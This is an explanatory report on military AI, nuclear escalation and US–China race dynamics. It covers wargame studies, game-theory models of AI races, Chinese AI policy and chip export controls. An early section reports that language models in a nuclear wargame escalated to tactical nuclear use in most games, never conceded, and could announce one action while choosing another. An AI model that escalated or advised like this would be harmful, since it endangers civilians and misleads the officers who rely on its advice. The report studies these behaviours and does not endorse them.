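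In a more recent experiment, described in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. The roughly 30 actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides moved at the same time. Occasionally the game replaced a move with a more violent one, and only the player whose move had changed knew that it was an accident.

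Payne reports that 95% of the games reached the level of tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes with smaller weapons on military targets. For each model, the share of its games that reached each level was:

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic nuclear attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

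Gemini was the only model to choose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because of accidents. In one of those games, it had ordered strikes "strictly limited to military targets", but an accident escalated them into a full nuclear exchange.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently under a deadline. In games with no time limit, it reached the tactical level 17% of the time and lost every game against another model. When it faced defeat by a fixed turn, it reached that level every time and won three-quarters of its games. A navy that tested such a model only in exercises without deadlines would misjudge it. None of the models made a concession, although eight of the available actions were concessions.

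The 95% figure needs careful interpretation. Payne's single scale ranks threatening a strategic nuclear attack above carrying out a tactical one, so a model that went straight to the threat may count as having used nuclear weapons even if it had detonated none. The game also rewarded winning, and every contest ended with a winner, so a concession looked more like defeat than it might to a real president. Payne built the deadlines into the scenarios, so he can't fully separate their effect from that of the story. The study had no human players for comparison, but in an earlier US-China wargame, the models could be more aggressive than national security experts.

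In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to choose a course of action in 151 nuclear-policy scenarios, each in many versions, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, the models threatened or used nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. Actual use was rare. Gemini, the model that chose it most often, did so 1.9% of the time.

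The results differ from Payne's partly because Payne counted whole games, while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns with two players, or 32 decisions. If each decision independently had a 2% chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use in a game would be 1 − 0.98³², or about 48%. The rest of the gap probably comes from pressure that builds from turn to turn, and from the way Payne's scale counts threats.

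Payne writes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions, and seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control. The simulations are more relevant to advice, which is what the special operations analyst wanted. The most useful result for that purpose comes from Jensen and colleagues, who put each question to a model five times, changing only the order of the options. All five answers agreed on just 43% of the escalation questions. An officer who asks once gets a confident answer and can't tell that asking again might have produced a different one. Asking several times would help, although it takes longer.

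### Who decides what is safe enough

The Pentagon has had an office to think about these problems since 2022, but only three of its ten posts were filled in February. Oliverio took that figure from findings published in October 2026 by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. Even fully staffed, the office would have had one person for every 300,000 of the department's staff. The vacancies don't prove that anyone fielded an unsafe system, since most testing happens elsewhere. But the Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office was also short of staff, because Hegseth had cut its workforce by about half in 2025.

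Khlaaf and West work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), they argue that there is a more basic problem than staffing: nobody can test whether a system is safe enough until someone has decided how much risk is acceptable, and no public body has done so for AI.

They contrast this with nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, helped found modern risk analysis during the nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union. Despite the race, he still wanted limits, and proposed that a nuclear plant should never expose people to more risk than they accept in everyday life, which he put at about 100 deaths a year per million people. He thought engineers should calculate the risks and society should decide, through its political institutions, which to accept.

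Khlaaf and West believe that AI companies, along with some organisations concerned with AI safety, have taken over the second job. By invoking a race with China or a threat to human existence, these groups make ordinary safety limits seem optional. The armed forces then adopt systems that would fail the standards for other critical equipment. Enemies can exploit the flaws, so the race would weaken the country it was meant to make safer.

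Hegseth's treatment of testing as a "blocker" fits this argument well. The argument is less fair to people who worry about existential risk, many of whom want to slow AI down. Elected politicians and their appointees openly chose speed at the Pentagon, so Khlaaf and West don't need a conspiracy of technologists to explain what happened there.

They also reject the standard that Lin and colleagues proposed to the Navy in 2008, that AI is safe enough if it makes no more mistakes than a person. They argue that AI fails in different and less predictable ways, so it should meet the standards for dangerous machinery. But a commander who refuses a tool still has to act, and will rely on tired people instead. If the tool would kill fewer civilians than those people would, that surely matters, even if it doesn't meet a fixed limit. A sensible rule would require AI to perform better than people on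 average and would also set a limit on its worst failures.

### Could AI prevent these mistakes?

People make terrible mistakes without AI. In August 2021 an American drone crew in Kabul watched a man for about eight hours, mistook him for a terrorist and killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children. An Air Force investigator found that the crew had interpreted everything they saw according to what they expected. Supporters of military AI argue that a system without such expectations, which never tires and can search every database at once, would catch some of these errors.

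In late February 2026, an American missile strike hit an Iranian elementary school. Many people blamed AI at first. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) put the deaths at more than 150 and reported that former officials and others familiar with the bombing campaign blamed humans. Investigators found that the military had missed an analyst's note and that its computer systems did not share information, according to Los Angeles Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. CNN's sources said the coordinates came from old intelligence, from before the records showed a school there.

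Software that connected those systems might have raised the alarm. On the *Vincennes*, Aegis already had the airliner's altitude and signal, so a simple program could also have announced that the aircraft was climbing. Larry Lewis had told the Navy that the same kind of gap lay behind most friendly fire.

This is good evidence that some deaths result from information that failed to reach the right person, but it does not show that AI has reduced such deaths. No public study appears to have measured whether it has, and some reports suggest the opposite. The Brennan Center, a policy institute in New York, says inaccurate AI-generated intelligence informed Israeli strikes in Gaza that killed scores of civilians, though Israel has said its analysts check targets independently.

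AI may still have contributed to the school strike. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, Military Times reported, or about one every 86 seconds. Planners had probably prepared many of those targets long before, but the more targets a system can offer, the more old records people have to recheck before launching missiles.

The risk therefore depends on the task. Software that wrongly warns that a target may be a school delays the strike while someone looks, whereas software that proposes the wrong target may get people killed. Armed forces could adopt warning software quickly at little risk to civilians, provided that crews did not take the absence of a warning as proof that a target was legitimate. But a false warning could make the crew of a ship under attack hold its fire when a missile is on the way, and the sailors of the *Stark* died because their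 ship did not respond in time.

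## Why would states race even when they fear the result?

A government that thinks AI is dangerous may still hurry to build it, because it fears a rival's AI more than its own. In 1950 the political scientist John Herz named the general problem the security dilemma. Even if no state wants a war, one arms to protect itself, its neighbours feel less safe and arm in response, and all of them end up with more weapons but no more security.

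Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, argued that the dilemma is worse or milder depending on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage, and on whether a state can tell a rival's defensive preparations from offensive ones. A border fortress worries the neighbours very little because it can't move. If every weapon were like that, states could protect themselves without frightening each other.

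A navy can use a model that finds software flaws to repair its own networks or break into someone else's, and outsiders can't tell which it intends. It is less clear whether AI favours attackers overall. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times as fast. By 2040 navies would have gained a century's worth of progress, perhaps enough to find submarines designed to stay hidden. An American admiral might want such sensors only to protect his ships, but Chinese officers would see a threat to the submarines they would use to retaliate after a nuclear attack. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* argues that what one side considers "reasonable hedging" looks like aggression to the other.

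### Two games with different answers

Suppose that two states can each race or hold back. The table gives the value of each outcome to a state in two different games, where a higher number is better:

| The state | Its rival | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races | Holds back | 5 | 3 |
| Holds back | Holds back | 3 | 4 |
| Races | Races | 1 | 2 |
| Holds back | Races | 0 | 0 |

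The prisoner's dilemma is named after a story about two captured criminals who must each decide whether to betray the other. RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) traces it to RAND work in the 1950s. In a version with two states, if the rival holds back, a state gets a payoff of 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better either way, so both states race and get 1, although both would have got 3 by holding back. A promise to hold back doesn't help unless someone can enforce it, because each state gains by breaking it.

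The stag hunt comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, while any one of them can leave to catch a hare. Here a state prefers to hold back if its rival does, and its decision depends on how far it trusts the rival. Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is better when

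4*p* > 2 + *p*, that is, when *p* > 2/3.

A state that is 60% sure that its rival will hold back should therefore race, even though both would be better off if neither did. If its rival reasons the same way, both will race, and each will believe that the other's decision to race proved it right.

Jervis expected states to cooperate more when they lose less by cooperating alone, and the calculation supports this. If a state that holds back alone gets 1 instead of 0, perhaps because it has good defences, the required level of trust falls from two thirds to one half.

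Whether AI is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends largely on how dangerous a race would be. If any race in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, by one state or both, has a chance *d* of ending in a disaster worth 0 to everyone, racing alone is worth 5(1 − *d*). Once *d* exceeds 40%, that is less than the 3 each state gets when both hold back, and the game becomes a stag hunt. At *d* = 50%, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same.

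Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, similarly argue that the United States would race to superintelligence only if it assumed that superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. But if both assumptions are true, a race would also be extremely dangerous, since it could lead to war between great powers, loss of control over the AI, or the erosion of liberal democracy. They conclude that states face a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also finds that adding shared risks to his games could make cooperation possible. Abraham, Kavner and Moon instead use the older prisoner's dilemma in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*.

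The trust argument works only if both governments believe in the danger. Suppose Washington puts *d* at 50% and Beijing puts it at 5%. For Beijing, racing alone is worth 4.75 and holding back together is worth 3, so it will race whatever Washington does. If Washington knows this, it should race too, despite its fear of the result, because by its own estimate racing is worth 0.5 and holding back is worth nothing.

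### Stopping when a rival might not

In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew all his competitors would pause too, and he said, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) begin *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and ask why such an agreement is so hard to get. They write about companies, but note that their model may also fit the United States and China.

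In the model, two firms keep improving a technology until they choose to stop for good. Each earns more by being ahead, but every advance at the frontier risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits. If the risk is low, a firm wants to continue regardless of what its rival does. Once the risk is high enough, each firm would stop if the other did. If each can immediately see when the other stops, neither goes past a definite point, because a firm that stops knows its rival will notice and then prefer to stop too.

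If news of a stop takes time to arrive, the firm that stops first falls behind while its rival unknowingly carries on, so each would rather stop second. If the delay is long enough, neither may ever stop, which makes disaster certain. Two sensible firms will also race to disaster if each thinks it fairly likely that the other is a "crazy type" that will never stop. Better monitoring usually helps, but when trust is moderate it can at first make things worse, because a firm that expects to learn soon whether its rival has stopped has a reason to wait before stopping itself.

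Disaster is certain in Fudenberg and Koh's model partly because they assume that the risk never falls as the technology advances. If researchers learned to make AI safer along the way, an endless race would not necessarily lead to disaster.

### How much safety can a leader afford?

Neither of the two simple games covers how careful a racing state would choose to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents the best-known model of that choice. Its competitors are "teams", which can be companies or states, and the first to build a powerful AI wins.

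Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

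Now suppose there are two teams that know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake by choosing a level just below *s* − *D*. Its AI would then work with a probability of about *s* − *D*, so that is also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − *e*)*s*. It gains by undercutting when

*s* − *D* > (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*.

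The leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most *D*/*e*, or full safety if *D*/*e* is 1 or more. With a lead of 0.2 and *e* = 1, its safety level can be no higher than 0.2, and the risk of disaster is 80%. At *e* = 0.5 the risk is 60%. At *e* = 0.2 the risk is zero, because the follower would rather lose to a careful leader than win recklessly.

The leader wins in all these cases. It takes the risk only because the follower is close behind and would undercut a more careful leader. A larger lead or less hostility would make the world safer. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) expects the US-China race to intensify as part of a broader rivalry, which probably means a higher *e* in the model. Politicians who call the contest a new Cold War may be raising it further.

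Armstrong and colleagues also varied the number of teams and what the teams know. They drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is high, skill matters more than cutting corners. For µ = 2 and *e* = 1, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
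| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. In that case, a team takes risks only if it knows it is weak, and with more teams the winner is less likely to be weak. At µ = 10, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%.

Unexpectedly, teams are safest when they know nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities, because a team that can't tell whether it is behind has less reason to gamble. Learning that a rival is close can be the most dangerous discovery. But whether knowing a rival's capability raises the risk depends on enmity. With two teams, *e* = 0.5 and µ = 1, the risk is 56% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if they know each other's. Spying on a rival, or publishing test results, can therefore make a race safer or more dangerous.

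### What changes when the better team can lose

The best team always wins in the 2013 model, but real research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added a measure of "decisiveness", *m*. If *k* is a state's capability minus its safety, the chance that state 1 beats state 2 is

e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂)),

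where e is the mathematical constant 2.718…, not enmity. When *m* is 1, a state whose *k* is 0.1 higher wins 52% of the time, so cutting corners gains it almost nothing. When *m* is 50, it wins 99% of the time.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues also found that when luck matters, states are safer if they know each other's capabilities, whereas Armstrong and colleagues found the opposite at high enmity. In one of Emery-Xu and colleagues' examples, openness becomes the more dangerous condition only above *m* = 6, where a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time. As in the earlier model, complete ignorance is never more dangerous than knowing only one's own capability.

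Emery-Xu and colleagues then also count the loser's carelessness as a source of risk, as it would be if both states ran dangerous tests before either won. States become less careful, because each bears the full slowdown from its own precautions, but its safety now depends partly on its rival's. When enmity is highest, this can halve the level of safety that states choose when they know nothing about their capabilities.

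*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that decide in each period whether to use a technology immediately or learn more about it first. The state that is behind, the laggard, waits if it is weak or if the two states are only moderately hostile. A capable laggard facing a bitter enemy uses the technology immediately despite the risk, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. This is the opposite of the earlier model, in which a close race was the most dangerous kind. The leader may therefore have a reason to help the laggard. *The IAEA Solution*, by Stafford and Trager, describes a bargain in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard gives up one kind of technology in return.

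Stafford and colleagues also found that making a technology safer can increase the danger. Suppose two states would both refuse to use a weapon with a 25% chance of causing a disaster, but would both use it if the chance were 15%. Reducing the weapon's risk from 25% to 15% would then raise the actual chance of disaster from zero to at least 15%. Further improvements would lower it again, so this is a reason to worry more about half-finished safety work than about safety work in general.

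Economists have since applied the same ideas to companies. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) studied firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Above a certain number of firms, all of them race even though each expects achieving AGI to leave it worse off. A firm that drops out gives up its chance at the prize but still faces the danger, because the others continue. States that fear AI could be in the same position.

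Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates that three competing companies would take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms the best human scientists, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common speed limit, they would take 69 months, and the chance would be about 4%. If only one company slowed down, its rivals would slow down only partly, so most of the benefit requires a rule that binds everyone. Gan adds that the voluntary White House accord of September 2026 sets no such limit.

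These figures are much less certain than they look. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of competition in the model so that companies would choose that speed. The model is therefore not evidence that companies will go that fast. It does estimate how much slower they would go if they acted together, but that estimate also depends heavily on how quickly safety research produces results.

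*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) also offers some experimental evidence. Its main results cover 338 people who played a game in pairs for at least five rounds. A safe choice moved a player one step forward. An unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more at the time, but raised the chance of a setback if they won or tied. The researchers predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no difference. In exploratory analyses, a player's odds of choosing the unsafe option were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just done so. Despite the paper's title, the effect of falling behind was less consistent across analyses. Players endangered only themselves, so the experiment can't show whether people would take the same risks with everyone's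 safety.

### Where the assumptions fail

All these models treat a state as a single person with one view of the danger. Officials in real governments disagree, as the practitioners in the 2026 national security survey did about loss of control. If officials differ that much about the danger of a race, some see a prisoner's dilemma and others see a stag hunt. Which game the state plays then depends on which officials make the decision.

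The models also assume one finish line. That might be right for superintelligence, if the first to build it gains an irreversible lead. But it is plainly wrong for the race to field AI in armed forces, where the state in second place can copy, adapt and try again. Richard Danzig, the former Navy Secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well the military absorbs it, and compared a force that can't do so to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. Without a finish line, states gain less from racing recklessly. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) found in *AI Safety and Competition* that competition can make firms rush, but can also make them wait to learn from their rivals' experiments.

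The 2013 model's most important assumption is probably that more safety always slows a team down. Some safety work also makes a system more useful, for example by making it follow instructions more reliably. Suppose that in the model only safety beyond the first 0.6 slows a team down. A leader ahead by 0.2 can then choose a safety level of 0.8 even at maximum enmity, because the follower can't gain any speed by going below 0.6. The risk of disaster falls from 80% to 20%. Nobody knows how much safety is possible without delay in frontier AI, but research that reduces the delay would help even if no state trusted another.

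### Who gains from a frightening estimate?

People inside a state may want a race for reasons that have little to do with the rival. Military services compete with each other for money, and a more dangerous enemy helps them justify a bigger budget. Companies have similar motives. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that the AI race would be effectively over if Chinese developers could use any data they liked while American companies could not train on copyrighted work. A court might agree with OpenAI about copyright for other reasons, but citing China made a commercial request sound like a matter of national survival. Company interests differ, though. Nvidia wants to sell chips in China and has lobbied against the export controls meant to slow China down.

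Programmes also gather momentum of their own. Einstein later said he would have done nothing to help the Manhattan Project had he known that Germany would fail to build a bomb. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the project to illustrate how states take fewer precautions as a race becomes more decisive. In 1939 and 1940, when estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing their results. Later, the Americans went ahead with the Trinity test although Edward Teller had once feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues had calculated that this was very unlikely, but some stayed worried until after the test. Germany had surrendered ten weeks before the test, so the race that started the project can't explain why it continued.

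Intelligence analysts can add to these pressures because they usually get more blame for missing a threat than for exaggerating one. In the stag hunt, a state that is 70% sure of its rival's restraint should hold back. If an analyst lowers that estimate to 60% out of caution, racing becomes the better choice.

During the Cold War, the United States raised military spending in response to an overestimate of the Soviet bomber fleet. At an air show near Moscow in 1955, the Soviet air force flew the same few heavy bombers past the spectators more than once. American intelligence agencies then predicted that the Soviet Union would have several hundred by the end of the decade, and Congress voted roughly $900 million extra for the Air Force. U-2 spy planes, which began flying over the Soviet Union in 1956, found little sign of such a fleet. The Soviet Union ended the decade with fewer than 200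 heavy bombers, and the United States had several times as many.

The "missile gap" followed almost at once. In October 1957 Nikita Khrushchev claimed that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", hoping to frighten the United States into giving way. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how the US Air Force came to believe that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. By 1961 the Soviet Union had four, and the United States had 40. Khrushchev's claim had instead frightened the United States into building more missiles, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000.

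Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute this to a lack of reliable information, since a state that thinks it is far behind and can't check will take more risks. They contrast it with the space race, in which the Soviet Union openly proved what it could do and the Americans rushed because the gap was small. The contrast is somewhat too neat, because the rocket that launched Sputnik in October 1957 was a version of the first Soviet long-range missile. They therefore treat the same machine as evidence of a narrow gap in one case and as part of a wide gap in the other.

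A model that treats the state as a single actor can't explain why the military services disagreed about Soviet strength, but the services' own interests can. In June 1961 Air Force intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had at least 120 missile launchers, while the Army and Navy thought it had no more than a few. All three had access to much the same evidence. The Air Force wanted more bombers and land-based missiles, which a large Soviet force would justify. The Navy was far closer to the truth, but a low estimate also suited it because it was competing with the Air Force for money to build its Polaris missile submarines.

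Estimates of a rival's progress can also be too low. In September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb, the CIA still thought mid-1953 the most likely date for one. Satellites eventually settled the argument about missiles because analysts could count launch sites in photographs, but a photograph of a data centre won't show what its owners are training there or how close they think they are to AGI.

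## Is China running the same race?

Foreign analysts infer Chinese leaders' goals for AI from government publications, military purchases and company releases. On this evidence, China is competing hard to put AI into factories, public services and weapons. There is much less sign of a race to superintelligence, the second of the two races Mark Beall described to Congress.

### What Chinese leaders have asked for

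China's cabinet, the State Council, issued a national AI strategy in July 2017. The council called AI "a new focus of international competition" and wanted China to gain a "first-mover advantage", according to DigiChina's English translation, *China's 'New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan'* (2017). China was to match the most advanced countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025, and become the world's "primary AI innovation center" by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The council also wanted civilian and military researchers to share their results. American fears of losing an AI race to China date from 2017, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

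Chinese leaders wanted to lead the world in AI, but they defined leadership broadly and set their numerical targets for industrial output. They also admitted that China lacked high-end chips and major original results in basic theory.

The State Council's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 is mostly about using AI. *Opinions of the State Council* (2025), CSET's translation of the policy, sets a target of more than 70% adoption of smart devices and AI agents by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. The devices include cars, phones and household appliances with AI in them, so the target is less demanding than it sounds. The council asked for research on basic theory and very large computing clusters, but gave far more space to uses such as breeding crops, teaching pupils and caring for old people. Transformer notes that the policy mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence.

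A month earlier, at a conference in Shanghai, Premier Li Qiang had proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, and his government had published an action plan for global AI governance. Chinese officials wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for making rules and offered to help poorer countries build up their AI. This is also a bid for leadership, since a country that supplies the models and helps write the standards gains influence over everyone who uses them. A few days before the conference, the Trump administration had published its own AI plan, which sought "global dominance". Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that a Chinese participant in Shanghai had complained that the American plan made it harder to argue for safety rules in China.

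### One phrase in the five-year plan

In March 2026 the National People's Congress approved the 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets national priorities until 2030. In it, Chinese leaders promised to encourage AI agents, robots and other technologies "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI", as translated in EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan*. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls this the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI.

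Whether the five-year plan mentions AGI depends on the translation. The Chinese phrase, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean "general-purpose AI", and it had already appeared in the 2017 strategy, in a list of topics for mathematical research. One reader objected on these grounds to a post on the forum LessWrong, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan*, which presented the plan's wording as a declared goal. Another contributor replied that a five-year plan carries more weight than the 2017 strategy because its priorities usually affect officials' promotions.

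That is a reason to take the phrase seriously, though it is only a few words in a very long document. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) takes "exploring pathways" as a sign that Beijing has not committed to a near date or a single technical route. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a collection of expert comments, the writer Johanna Costigan notes that Li left AGI out of his work report for the coming year. She concludes that Beijing sees it as a worthwhile long-term subject for researchers.

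Observers also disagree about the plan's tone. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) highlights its promise of "extraordinary measures" to lead in AI, quantum technology and other fields, while Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) finds the government "remarkably subdued" about AI. Martin Chorzempa, an economist at the Peterson Institute, counted 52 mentions of AI, compared with six in the previous plan. He thinks the plan is strikingly similar to Trump's AI Action Plan, since both governments treat AI as part of a strategic competition and want to develop and spread it faster. The two plans differ mainly on the role of the state. Washington hopes to speed up companies by removing rules, while Beijing intends to organise computing power, data and domestic chip production itself.

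### Intelligentised warfare

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, divides its modernisation into three overlapping stages. Mechanisation gave it engines and armour, and "informatisation" connected its units through networks and sensors. In the third stage, "intelligentisation", AI is supposed to combine sensor data, recommend plans and coordinate groups of drones, so that commanders can act faster than their enemy. The new five-year plan prioritises this stage and unmanned and autonomous systems, according to the defence publisher Janes. The US Navy has much the same ambition in its Bits2Effects Cycle.

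Purchase records show that the PLA is buying AI as well as writing about it. In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy of Georgetown University examined 343 AI-related contracts from 2020 and estimated that the PLA spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. It was buying autonomous vehicles and software for intelligence analysis, predictive maintenance and electronic warfare. A later Georgetown study found 2,857 AI-related contract awards in 2023 and 2024. Most of the organisations that won at least two were neither state-owned defence companies nor research institutes.

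These are tools for fighting and running an army, so they belong to the race to field AI. They are weak evidence for or against a Chinese AGI programme, because the researchers could see only the contracts the PLA made public, and a secret programme would be unlikely to advertise for suppliers. The purchases also don't show that the equipment works well. In a 2024 review of articles by Chinese defence experts, Sam Bresnick, also at Georgetown, found widespread doubts about whether AI was trustworthy enough for war and whether the PLA had the data and testing it needed. Pentagon officials share many of these doubts.

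### Four months behind, or seven?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models, which anyone can download, were about four months behind the best closed ones. This gap only roughly matches the one between China and the United States, though people often treat the two as the same. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese and the leading closed ones are American, but American companies also release open models, and Chinese laboratories can keep theirs closed. In July Britain's AI Security Institute tested two Chinese models on cyber tasks and estimated that they were four to seven months behind the leaders.

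A gap in months is hard to interpret without knowing how fast the leaders are improving. Suppose the length of task that the best models can complete doubles every four months. A rival four months behind can then complete tasks half as long, and one seven months behind can complete tasks about 30% as long, because 2^(7/4) is about 3.4. If the length doubled every year instead, a rival seven months behind could complete tasks about two thirds as long. A rival can therefore stay the same number of months behind while the gap in capability keeps growing.

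Both estimates also depend on models that outsiders can test, so they miss any lead a company holds in models it hasn't released. Copying makes a gap even harder to interpret. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China Bulletin* (2026) reports accusations that the Chinese laboratories Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai used large-scale distillation, training their models on the outputs of other developers' models. A laboratory that relies on this method may stay four months behind indefinitely, but it would lose the benefit once it caught up.

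As of 10 March 2026, Chinese developers had made seven of the 28 highest-scoring language models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, according to Caixin. That share, a quarter, was second only to that of the United States, but the count gives the best model and the 28th equal weight.

Estimates of computing power differ on which country is ahead. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) cites a white paper from CAICT, a Chinese state-backed research institute, which gave China 39% of the world's AI computing capacity and the United States 31%. In 2025, Epoch AI surveyed the large AI supercomputers it could identify and found about 75% of their computing power in the United States and 15% in China. Its survey covered only a minority of the world's total and probably missed some Chinese machines. National totals also don't show whether any developer has the thousands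 of advanced chips, working together, needed to train a frontier model. Kendra Schaefer, of Trivium China, told DigiChina that many Chinese organisations run their own small data centres, which compete for the same scarce chips and use them less efficiently than large cloud companies would.

Neither country clearly leads even in adopting AI. The law professor Angela Huyue Zhang wrote in the same collection that robotaxis operate in more than 20 Chinese cities, while companies could run them commercially in only six American ones by March 2026. But Schaefer cited a cloud utilisation rate of about 28% in China and 60% in the United States, which matters because many organisations get their AI through the cloud. The United States probably leads in the best models and in the computing power to train them, but that doesn't mean it leads in robots or in getting AI into military units that know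 how to use it.

### How the chip controls work

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began to require a licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to China, and it normally refused applications. Officials identified these chips by two measures. The first was the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, with a limit of 4,800. The second was the speed at which the chip exchanges data with other chips, with a limit of 600 gigabytes per second. This speed matters because training divides the work among thousands of chips.

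Nvidia's A100 chip performed 624 trillion eight-bit operations per second, which gave it a score of 624 × 8 = 4,992, and it exchanged data at 600 gigabytes per second. A chip needed a licence only if it reached the limits on both measures, and the A100 did. Nvidia then made a version for China, the A800, that calculated just as fast but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second, so Nvidia could sell it without a licence.

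The rules also covered chips made in other countries, including Taiwan, if the manufacturer used American technology. They restricted sales of the machines that make advanced chips and stopped Americans from helping Chinese factories produce them. The controls have changed repeatedly since then:

| Date | Change in American policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Officials dropped the data-exchange test and added a limit on performance for a chip's size | Nvidia could no longer sell the A800 or the faster H800, and designed the weaker H20 |
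| December 2024 | Officials restricted the fast memory that AI chips need | Chinese chipmakers had more trouble getting parts |
| April 2025 | The Trump administration required a licence for the H20 | Sales stopped |
| July and August 2025 | It agreed to license the H20 in return for 15% of the revenue | Sales became legal, but Chinese officials discouraged them |
| December 2025 | Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the government | A much stronger chip became available in principle |
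| January 2026 | The Commerce Department began to consider H200 sales case by case | Nvidia had to have the chips tested in the United States and limit Chinese sales to half of American ones |

The H200 decision was a large change. On the 2022 measure, the H200 scores 15,832, more than six times the H20's 2,368 and over three times the original limit.

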